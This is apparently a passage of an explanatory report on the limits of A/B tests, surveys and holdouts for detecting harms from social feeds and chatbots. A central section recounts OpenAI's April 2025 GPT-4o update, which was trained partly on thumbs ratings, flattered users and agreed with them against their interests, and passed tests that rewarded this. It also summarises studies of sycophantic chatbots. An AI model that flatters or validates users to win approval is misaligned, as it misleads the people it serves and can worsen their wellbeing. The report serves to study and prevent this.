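| Shift to detect | Answers per group | Prompts per group at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 standard deviations | 39,200 | 2 million |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

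Kuaishou also shows its question on only 0.5% of views. At that rate, 7.8 million prompts would take almost 1.6 billion video views in each group.

Facebook's result on top satisfaction ratings would be even harder to confirm. If 30% of people normally gave the highest rating, a 0.5% increase would bring the figure to 30.15%. Detecting that change with 80% probability would take about 1.5 million answers per group. A 2019 document cited by Cunningham and colleagues says that even large ranking changes produced "non-significant or barely significant" results for satisfaction with the news feed. Another, from 2020, calls such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

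The survey of 100,000 people was more precise. With an even split between the two groups, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.018 standard deviations in well-being. A much larger average effect is therefore unlikely, though this conclusion is weaker if the split was uneven. A small average effect could still include a large effect on a few people.

Asking the same people before and after the change can reduce the number needed. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, then:

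people per group = answers per group × 2 × (1 − r)

If people's answers to the two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 63,000 people per group instead of 157,000. But each person has to answer twice, and those who quit the service between surveys drop out of the comparison.

### Do feeds change attitudes?

The best-known experiments on this question took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academic researchers and Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants, for example by putting posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. Such changes typically moved attitudes such as political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and the effects were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The chronological feeds sharply reduced time spent on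 the platforms, so a change can have a large effect on behaviour without a measurable effect on attitudes.

These results show that changing one person's feed for a few months has little average effect on that person's politics, but they do not measure what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that a ranking algorithm also influences what people choose to post.

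*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested feed changes that researchers had designed to improve attitudes. The trial used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned participants to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One added news from credible sources, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones.

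On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting so small an effect by comparing single answers would take about 21,500 people per group, but the researchers needed fewer because they compared changes since a first survey. They found no effect on well-being. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

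The participants also rated their experience on the platforms slightly lower, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the feeds may have needed more testing with users, or that news about political opponents may be unpleasant to read. So a platform that required every change to maintain user satisfaction might have rejected these feeds even though they slightly reduced hostility.

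The trial may have understated what a platform could achieve, because the extension did not work on phones. Many participants also dropped out. The researchers received 16,823 responses to the first survey and only 3,739 to the last, but found no significant difference between those who left and those who stayed.

### Wording, bunched answers and missing people

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the results. Workshop participants reported that people often answer differently when asked if a post angers them than when asked if it would anger other people. Answers also often differ between asking people if they like a post and asking if they think it is good for the world.

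This lets a company choose a question because it expects a particular answer. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Choosing the question this way made the survey useful for justifying decisions to demote misinformation, but weaker as independent evidence that those decisions were right. A company could avoid this problem by choosing the question before it knows which policy the answers will support.

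Answers also bunch at the top of the scale. Participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 out of 5, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. If a viewer already gives decent videos a 5, the survey can't detect an improvement from decent to excellent. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding."

The few people who respond may also differ from everyone else. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) offers a rare estimate of the difference, though from customer service rather than a feed. It used a model to predict satisfaction from the transcripts of 8,880 customer contacts. The 537 contacts with a completed survey had an average predicted score of 3.62 out of 5, and the rest averaged 2.91. The predicted average for all contacts was about 2.95, so the respondents alone would have made customers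 look much happier than they were. However, the researchers could check the model's predictions only for the people who had responded.

TikTok tries to correct for this by predicting how likely each person is to respond and giving more weight to answers from people who rarely do:

weight of an answer = 1 / predicted chance of answering

Suppose the app shows 100,000 prompts. Keen users get 20,000 of them, answer 6% of the time and like 80% of the videos. Everyone else gets 80,000, answers 1% of the time and likes 50%. The raw result is 1,360 likes in 2,000 answers, or 68%. The weighted result is 56%, which is correct for everyone who saw the prompt.

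In one of TikTok's tests, the correction more than doubled the measured drop. After an update to the survey model, the share of answers that called a video sexual fell by 1.44% in the raw data and by 3.9% after weighting.

But weighting fails if the people who answer have different opinions from similar people who don't, for example because annoyed users are less likely to respond. This can also distort an A/B test. Suppose 80 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied people answer in the control group. If the change being tested only makes half of the dissatisfied people in an otherwise identical treatment group stop answering, measured satisfaction there is 89% instead of 80%, although nobody is happier.

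### Wanting something now and endorsing it later

Surveys often disagree with behaviour because people click on things they would not choose on reflection. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Platforms have mostly relied on revealed preferences, partly because stated preferences may not predict behaviour and people may give the answer they think is expected.

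Milli and colleagues measured the gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

People rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it would have looked better in an experiment judged by time. It would also have looked slightly better in a survey averaged over all tweets, because the lower ratings appeared only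 when the researchers looked at political tweets separately.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. It drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more posts available might get a different result.

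What people say they want can be bad for others or for public debate. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that platforms that asked users about nudity, bad language or partisan posts were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. A satisfaction survey can show that people dislike clickbait, but the same people may rate hate speech from their own side favorably.

Stated preferences can also be aspirational. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) screened Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Of the 38 who met the other requirements, 34 engaged with posts that didn't match the news they said they wanted. The 20 participants the researchers then studied said they wanted high-quality news but often chose posts from less reliable sources. These participants blamed the algorithm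 for prioritizing engagement. Because some may also have overstated their interest in serious news, the researchers had them design a feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves.

Letting people reconsider while they browse may give better answers than a single question. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that occasionally asked people what they wanted from YouTube Shorts and adjusted their feeds to match. Over ten days, 49.3% of the videos in these feeds matched what users had said they wanted, compared with 20.3% for people who had to update their preferences and adjust their feeds themselves. The study had only 15 participants and measured success by the same stated preferences that the extension was designed to satisfy.

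The timing of a survey question also matters. Kuaishou's survey can appear once someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, which is too early to measure regret about a whole evening of scrolling. Some platforms instead ask about a person's last session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to think, but it misses anyone who regretted the session enough to leave for good.

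## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its A/B tests

Chatbot companies also collect opinions straight after an answer, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that people in its A/B tests had liked, then began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people or agreed with them even when this was against their interests. OpenAI later published what its checks had found before the launch, so outsiders can see how the update got through.

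### Four steps before the launch

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model behind ChatGPT. It combined many small adjustments that teams had tested separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the combined model.

| Step | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, testing mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
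| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

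None of the evaluations OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the release was premature, given OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement."

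### Ratings as both reward and test

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

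Thumbs ratings were also one of the metrics in the A/B test. If people tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the result then looks like an improvement in the test.

Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 60% of frank answers and 66% of flattering ones, although both kinds are equally useful. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60%, the thumbs-up rate rises from 61.2% to 63.6%, but the answers are no more useful. By Chou's formula, about 6,500 ratings per group would be enough to detect that rise, so even a small test would probably show a significant gain.

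The other A/B metrics were not fully independent either. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by Low (2025), describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Similar comparisons produced an internal metric called the "win rate." Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe. Even if usage was not a direct training reward, people can come back to a chatbot for the same flattery that makes them press thumbs-up. Agreement among the three metrics was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would have been.

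In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each adjustment had looked beneficial separately but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. That could explain why the problem didn't show up in the separate tests, but not why it didn't show up in the final A/B test, which used the combined model.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

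OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday, OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

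The fault became clear within three days of public use, after an A/B test had missed it. The people complaining may have been a vocal minority whose views would barely have changed an average. They could also compare their conversations with other people's. Someone in a small test sees only their own conversations and may think the praise is deserved, but that is harder to believe once thousands of other people post similar praise from ChatGPT.

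### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for *The New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success for the team behind ChatGPT. Engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

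OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about that second result. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent visits are therefore not a reliable sign that someone is doing well, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

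The employees and OpenAI give different accounts of what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the *Times*, the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the specific problem before the launch.

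The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored one. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the March version was the control in the A/B test, it was a poor baseline, because the test could show only how much worse the new model was than one that was already sycophantic.

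The most serious harm reported occurred over a longer period than those few days in April. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and families have accused it of putting engagement ahead of safety. One of those who died, a California teenager named Adam Raine, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH existed.

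OpenAI has admitted that it missed the sycophancy, that the behaviour raised mental health concerns, and that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. It has not accepted that ChatGPT caused these crises, and says it is still unclear how large a part AI played. The cases can't settle this, because nobody knows how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. They also can't show how much harm HH did by itself.

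### Do people rate flattery higher?

Controlled experiments mostly support the idea that users' ratings favour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. In one follow-up experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

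People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, according to the paper's 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They also became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The two groups were equally likely to describe their chatbot in terms such as "objective" and "fair", so a survey question about bias might not have revealed the difference.

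The comparison overstates how much people like flattery. The researchers told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the gap in ratings probably reflects a dislike of criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they did not say its advice was more useful.

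The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal dilemmas with an assigned chatbot 12 times. People rated the sycophantic version as more helpful throughout and felt better after using it. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome and chose topics where flattery could do damage, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

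Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to discuss policy or improve an email. People rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. But they did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, which was already fairly agreeable.

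That could mean that flattery stops helping beyond a certain point. The samples may also have been too small to detect a difference, since each task had only about 50 people per version. By Chou's formula, a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.56 standard deviations.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

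OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the best evidence that the new tests affected the company's models. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

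These are large improvements, but OpenAI again used a similar measure for training and testing, and it does not say whether it used the same grader for both. If the grader misses subtle flattery, training could replace obvious flattery with the subtle kind. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this worry while welcoming the short-term improvement.

In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That month, OpenAI updated the default model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%.

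Sycophancy persists in newer models. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the default GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions. On a separate test of factual accuracy, in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model was right 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% of the time when its instructions put accuracy first. It could therefore hold on to a correct answer more often than it did by default. The study did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models have improved.

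The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI later withdrew it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." OpenAI says it has limited how much such feedback influences training and balances it with expert review.

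### Which check could have caught it, and when

A guardrail metric for sycophancy would have been the quickest check. OpenAI could have measured it on answers to fixed prompts before any user saw the update, and Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI could also have graded a sample of answers from the A/B test. Suppose the old model's answers were sycophantic 10% of the time and the new model's 15%. By Chou's formula, grading about 700 answers from each group, all from different users, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a small test could collect that many on its first day. The guardrail would also need a fixed upper limit, or each update could be slightly more sycophantic than the last and still pass.

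A satisfaction survey could have detected the problem within weeks, but only with the right question. Asking people whether they liked the answer would have repeated the bias in the thumbs ratings. Asking about their relationships might have revealed what Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks, and detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes only about 400 answers per group. But many people use ChatGPT for code or homework. If one user in ten discussed personal problems as often as the trial's participants, the average effect would shrink to 0.02, and the survey would need about 39,000 answers per group.

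A longer A/B test or a holdout would probably not have helped if OpenAI had tracked the same metrics. The sycophantic chatbot's ratings stayed higher for all three weeks of the trial, and no published data show that flattery eventually drives users away. If it does, a holdout might have shown this after months, during which some of the most vulnerable people would have used the flattering version. A small test would also have included too few severe crises to show whether their number had changed.

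A surrogate index based on ratings and return visits would have done worse, because it would have predicted long-term success from the misleading early gains.

The testers who did the vibe check gave the only known warning before the launch. One correct warning doesn't show how reliable such testers are, because OpenAI has not published how often they objected to updates that turned out fine. But the company could have tested their complaint before deciding whether to trust them or the metrics. It could have delayed the launch for a few days, turned the complaint into a question about individual answers, and graded a sample of answers from each version.

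## Harms that these checks do not measure

A guardrail for sycophancy could have caught the ChatGPT update, because the fault was common and easy to grade once someone looked for it. All four checks can miss other harms. Some do not reduce retention, some affect too few people to show up in a comparison, and some also affect the control group.

### Compulsive use and retention

Guardrails, holdouts and surrogate indices mostly help a company protect its north-star metric, which is often retention. But retention is only a proxy for whether a service is good for people, and it counts people who regret their visits. So even a surrogate index that predicted retention perfectly would give a higher score to a change that made the app harder to stop using.

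The usual reply is that unhappy users eventually leave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in February 2026 at a trial over social media addiction. He asked why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). He also called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*) and said Meta had dropped its earlier goals for time spent (Education Week, 2026).

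The reply assumes that people can stop when they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested this with about 2,000 American adults. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

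To measure self-control, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool that blocked each app after a daily limit. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% set one, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though someone who can already stop at will would have little reason to pay for it.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Social media may still benefit its users overall. The researchers put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but they cite estimates that single platforms give their users $50 billion to over $300 billion in value. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers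 guided them through setting their limits, so the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

### Why regret may not show up until people quit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model in which engagement rises while people get less and less from a service. After each item in a feed, there is a chance q that the person still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item triggers an impulse, so that the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth 1. In the basic version of the model, this gives:

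items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − 1) / (1 − q) − p / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and q is 0.9, so that people want ten items on average. The platform then makes its feed more and more impulsive:

| Chance of an impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

People in the model foresee how long they will stay, so they stop opening the app at 0.92. Until then, each step makes visits longer without driving anyone away. The platform could also have reached 19 items by making its content interesting enough to keep people that long. Each visit would then be worth 19 instead of 1, but it would be the same length.

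So the reply is correct in this model, but people leave only after the service has lost almost all its value to them. Real users may stay even longer. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original paper on the 2020 experiment, reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form.

People may also stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. Active users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok alone and $47 to quit Instagram alone. But they would pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram to have all participating students at their university quit, themselves included. The most common reason they gave for still using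 the apps was fear of missing out.

The same experiment with map apps did not produce this reversal, so a general dislike of technology probably does not explain it. The average might differ among other students, since only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part. Still, many of these users would rather the product did not exist, yet they all count as successes in a retention metric. A satisfaction survey could include a question about this preference, but asking whether they liked the last video would not reveal it.

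### Harms too rare for a test

A platform can care about a harm, define it well and still be unable to detect it. Suppose a change raises the number of people who suffer a serious harm from 10 to 12 per 100,000. For such a rare event, the variance is almost the same as the rate, which averages 0.00011 across the two groups. Chou's formula gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.00011 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million users per group

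Among 500 million users, the change would cause 10,000 more cases. In a test with 100,000 users per group, the company would expect 12 cases in the group with the change and 10 in the other. About 30% of the time, the more harmful version would have fewer cases by chance.

The largest platforms have enough users for the bigger test, since a 1% holdout of 500 million users contains five million people. But this assumes that the company records every case that occurs during the comparison. If it records only one in ten, it needs ten times as many people, or 43 million per group. If the 10 and 12 are yearly figures, a two-week test includes about one twenty-sixth of the cases and needs about 112 million people per group, even with perfect records. Many serious harms, such as a suicide attempt or an eating disorder, happen away from the app, so the company may never record them.

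A team could look for a more common warning sign instead, such as a feed dominated by videos about self-harm. If 1% of users have such a feed, detecting an increase to 1.2% takes only about 43,000 people per group. But the warning sign is a surrogate for the harm, and a change could affect the harm without affecting the sign.

### Large effects behind a small average

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Effects can also cancel out. If nine-tenths of users see 1% less harmful content and the rest see 9% more, the average doesn't change.

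A guardrail on an average can show only an improvement even when some users see more harmful content. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with eight million users of an Indian video app, which replaced some users' personalized feeds with randomly chosen posts. Over a month, those users saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts on average, which were mainly abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the number fell 49% from a control-group average of 38. But users who had previously seen the fewest saw 13 instead of 10.

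A team needs less data if it knows which group to examine. If a change affects only a tenth of users, the average effect within that group is ten times the average across all users. Detecting it takes a hundredth as many people, provided the metric varies as much within the group as across all users. Because only one user in ten belongs to the group, the whole test can be a tenth of the size. But the team has to be able to identify the group's members. Platforms can separate users by country, age or past activity, while they usually have no record of who has an eating disorder. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms, as adding guardrails does.

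Experts disagree about how often this matters. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms said they often saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others thought that most changes affected groups in similar proportions. But equal proportions can mean unequal harm, since a 10% increase in harmful videos adds one for someone who sees ten and 20 for someone who sees 200. Platforms can partly address this by tracking the most exposed people as well as the average. The same paper cites work at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the most exposed 5% of users.

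### Effects that reach the control group

An A/B test misses anything that changes both groups equally. On a social network, a person's activity may depend on what their friends get:

activity = usual level + a × (1 if the person has the change, otherwise 0) + b × share of friends who have it

Suppose a new ranking rewards angry posts. Having the ranking makes a person 2% more active, but friends' posts make that person 3% less active if all of those friends have it too. In a test with an equal split, about half of everyone's friends have the new ranking, so friends' posts reduce activity by 1.5% in both groups. The treatment group is then 0.5% above its usual level and the control group 1.5% below, so the measured gain is 2%. Once the ranking is launched to everyone, activity is 1% below its usual level.

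Running the test longer does not help, and neither does a holdout. If 95% of users have the new ranking, both groups lose about 2.85%, and the difference is still 2%. A surrogate index would project this false gain into the future. A survey that compares the two groups' answers can fail in the same way. The company could compare all users before and after the launch, but it would lose the benefits of random assignment.

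When people compete for a limited supply, a test can instead overstate a feature's effect. Suppose two equal groups of travellers want the last 100 rooms in a city, and a new feature helps the treatment group book faster. That group gets 55 rooms and the control group gets 45. The test shows a 22% increase in bookings, although the hotels would have sold the same 100 rooms without the feature.

Tests on a small share of users also miss how creators would respond to a full launch. In Kalra's experiment, 1% of the app's users got the random feed, so the results show only how viewers respond to the existing supply of posts. That supply could be very different a year after a full launch. Cunningham and colleagues point out the same gap in the long experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on creators or friends.

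Some effects occur outside the service or fall on people who do not use it. The students' $55 valuation measures what TikTok is worth to one person while everyone else stays on it. It leaves out the harm to people who feel excluded because they don't use the app. In Kalra's experiment, the people most affected by the random feed reported spending more time on other apps. From its own logs, the company could see that they had left but not what they watched next. Effects on public debate are even harder to measure. If a feed makes an election more hostile, people in both experimental groups are affected, so comparing the groups can miss the harm.

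### Randomizing clusters, regions or creators

Companies can recover some of these effects by randomizing something larger than a user. In a cluster experiment, analysts divide the network into groups of people who mostly interact with each other, then give the change to everyone in some groups and no one in the others. If 80% of each person's friends are in the same cluster, treated people have the change among 90% of their friends on average, and control users among 10%. The measured difference is:

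a + 0.8 × b = 2% − 0.8 × 3% = −0.4%

This is still smaller than the true loss of 1%, but it has the right sign. The company can also combine the two designs to estimate b. The ordinary test gives a = 2%, so the cluster result implies that b is (−0.4 − 2) / 0.8, or −3%.

Randomizing clusters instead of individuals reduces statistical power, because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike. With m people per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the test needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many users to reach the same power. For clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 11 times as many.

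Randomizing whole cities or regions includes more of the indirect effects. If everyone in a city gets the new booking feature, the company can use total rooms sold there to check whether the feature created any bookings. It can also survey non-users, or look for harms in local records that its own logs lack, such as hospital admissions. But there are few cities, and they differ. If the standard deviation of normal changes in the outcome across cities is 5%, a test with 20 cities in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 4.4%. National politics and trends among creators also cross city boundaries, so this design would miss much of their effect.

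A company can learn how creators respond by randomizing creators instead of viewers. It might demote clickbait from half of the accounts that post it, for every viewer, and compare what the two groups post over the following months. But some of the views that the demoted accounts lose will go to the control group, so the difference in views between the groups will exaggerate the effect. If the demoted accounts lose 10% of their views and the control accounts gain 10%, the groups will end up about 20 percentage points apart.

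### Heavy users in short tests

A test also has to include the people whom the change will affect. Someone who uses a service every day is certain to appear in a two-week test. Someone with a one-in-seven chance of visiting on any given day has an 88% chance of appearing, and someone with a one-in-thirty chance of visiting has a 38% chance. If occasional visitors react differently to the change, the test gives too much weight to frequent visitors.

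*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a site with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two-thirds of whom are daily visitors, who make up only half of the site's users.

The researchers show that doubling the length of a test roughly halves this bias. They use that pattern to correct the estimate from a test of k days:

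corrected effect = k × estimate from k days − (k − 1) × estimate from k − 1 days

In one of their simulated populations, the true effect is 0.333. According to their formula, a one-day test would estimate it at 0.667 on average, and a two-day test at 0.5. The corrected estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.667, or 0.333. The correction also reduced the bias in a simulation with a novelty effect, but did not remove it.

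In their correction for heavy-user bias, Wang and colleagues assume that the change does not affect how often people visit, which they say is true of most experiments. The correction is therefore least reliable when a change drives people away. It also can't measure the change's effect on people who will join later. Sigerson and colleagues list heavy-user bias and the arrival of new kinds of users as unsolved problems in predicting long-term effects.

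### When a worse product keeps more people at first

Even a test that includes every current user can be misleading, because a change affects who will be using the product later. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows how a change can raise both retention and average recommendation quality during a test, then lower both in the long run. In this model, new users arrive in every period, and each user's chance of leaving for good is:

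chance of leaving = (1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations, and e is a hidden trait that makes some people more likely to stay. The number of users settles when as many people leave as join.

Suppose a period is a month and 10,000 people join each month, half in a segment that gets good recommendations (q = 0.75) and half in one that gets poor ones (q = 0.25). In each segment, e is 0.75 for half the newcomers and 0.25 for the rest. In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises quality to about 0.44 in the poorly served segment but lowers it to about 0.70 in the other.

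| | Well-served segment | Poorly served segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at launch | 53,333 | 17,778 | 71,111 |
| Monthly departures, old algorithm | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Departures in the first month, new algorithm | 5,938 | 3,750 | 9,688 |
| Users in the long run, new algorithm | 44,912 | 23,704 | 68,616 |

A one-month test would show 3% fewer departures, and average quality would rise from 0.625 to 0.637. If the company then launches the algorithm, the number of users grows for two months and stays above the old level until the seventh month. But the number of users eventually settles 3.5% below the old level, and average quality falls to 0.611.

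The total rises and then falls because the segments adjust at different speeds, not because anyone in the model changes their mind about the product. People in the poorly served segment used to leave quickly, so keeping more of them has an immediate effect. The most loyal users in the other segment leave so slowly that half of their eventual decline takes nine months to appear.

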